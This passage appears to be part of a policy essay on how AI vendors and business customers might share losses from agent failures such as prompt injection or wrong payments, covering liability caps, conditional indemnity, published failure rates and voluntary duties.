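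OpenAI compares prompt injection with online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses that training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users or suggests that people should accept the problem.

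The Decoder is right that a firm can't retrain the model, although the firm can still limit the damage a successful attack could do. The comparison with scams is also a poor guide to who should pay. A firm usually bears the loss when a fraudster deceives its clerk, but the firm hired and trained that clerk, whereas the vendor trained the agent.

One good reply from vendors is that users differ in how much risk they want to take. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when the work affects other teams. If vendors had to pay for every mistake, they might forbid the faster option, even for people who would gladly accept the risk.

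Vendors also can't see every deployment. Anthropic's auto mode trusts only the current code project by default, and users must specify which other systems belong to them. Without that information, the check can't distinguish a company's own storage from a stranger's. Similarly, when an agent makes payments, its vendor may not know that a supplier has changed banks.

The most serious reply is that vendor liability would raise prices. If the vendor had to cover all the firm's losses, it would need to add about $4,000 to its $600 annual fee. Some customers would stop buying, including those who use the agent only for small bills and would lose little from a mistake. Herbosch adds that an imperfect product may still be useful, and that society may gain from its later improvement in ways the vendor can't charge for. Too much liability could keep such products off the market. Schneier also acknowledges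 that liability could rule out many current uses of agents.

But the $4,000 loss exists whoever pays it. If the vendor were fully liable, it would include the loss in its price and have a strong reason to build the $20 program. The expected loss would then fall to $400, and the vendor could charge about $1,020. The firm now pays a $600 fee and bears $4,000 in expected losses, so it would be much better off. However, a firm with full cover has less reason to keep its ledger up to date or limit what the agent can spend.

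Imperfect prevention doesn't justify leaving the whole loss with the user. The case for making the user bear the loss is strongest when they ignored a specific warning or gave the agent access it didn't need, and weakest when the vendor could have stopped the failure cheaply and the user had no realistic chance of noticing it.

### Ways to share the loss

A contract could raise the liability cap for certain failures. The vendor might keep its usual $600 cap but pay up to $10,000 when its agent sends money to an account that isn't in the ledger. It would be better to define the failure by what happened than by its cause, because the log may not show whether the agent invented a number or misread one. Unless the contract also covered mix-ups between suppliers, the firm would still bear most of the loss from the Marlow Paint mix-up, since both suppliers are in the ledger.

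Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* reports that Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge recommends similar terms for business customers. He suggests they negotiate a warranty of accuracy for their particular use and partial cover for losses from serious inaccuracies in high-stakes work. He also wants vendors to disclose known problems and tell customers about new ones. Large banks have the bargaining power to demand these terms, but a firm that pays $600 a year probably doesn't.

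A vendor could also accept liability only if the customer uses its safeguards. Treude notes that OpenAI's copyright indemnity already works this way. For payments, the vendor might require the customer to allow payments only to accounts in the customer's ledger and to leave automatic checks switched on. Both sides would then have a reason to prevent losses.

The conditions would have to be easy to verify, such as having a safeguard turned on, which a log can show. A vendor could dispute almost any claim if it had to pay only when the customer's oversight was "appropriate". A requirement to review every payment carefully would also defeat many claims, because people often miss mistakes and a log can't show how closely they read a request.

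Publishing failure rates would make the warning more useful, though the firm would still bear the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some attack success rates, but vendors choose their own tests and the results are often hard to compare. The firm would learn more from the number of wrong payments per 1,000 invoices, measured by an outsider on a realistic mix of invoices. If the firm could compare two vendors on that figure, both would have a reason to improve even without accepting liability.

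Finally, a provider can voluntarily accept duties to its customers. Loyal Agents proposes contracts in which providers accept duties such as loyalty, care, confidentiality, disclosure and confirmation of important actions. A company that builds a bookkeeping agent on someone else's model could accept these duties even if the model's vendor doesn't. For example, it might promise to confirm every new account number with the customer and to pay if it fails to.

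None of the four consumer products in the project's survey came with such promises. A bookkeeping company that made them would take on losses that the model's vendor disclaims, so it would probably have to charge more than its competitors. Firms that have already lost a payment might buy from it, but others may not see why they should pay extra. Khater expects insurers to change this by asking businesses for evidence that they share the risk with their AI providers before covering it.
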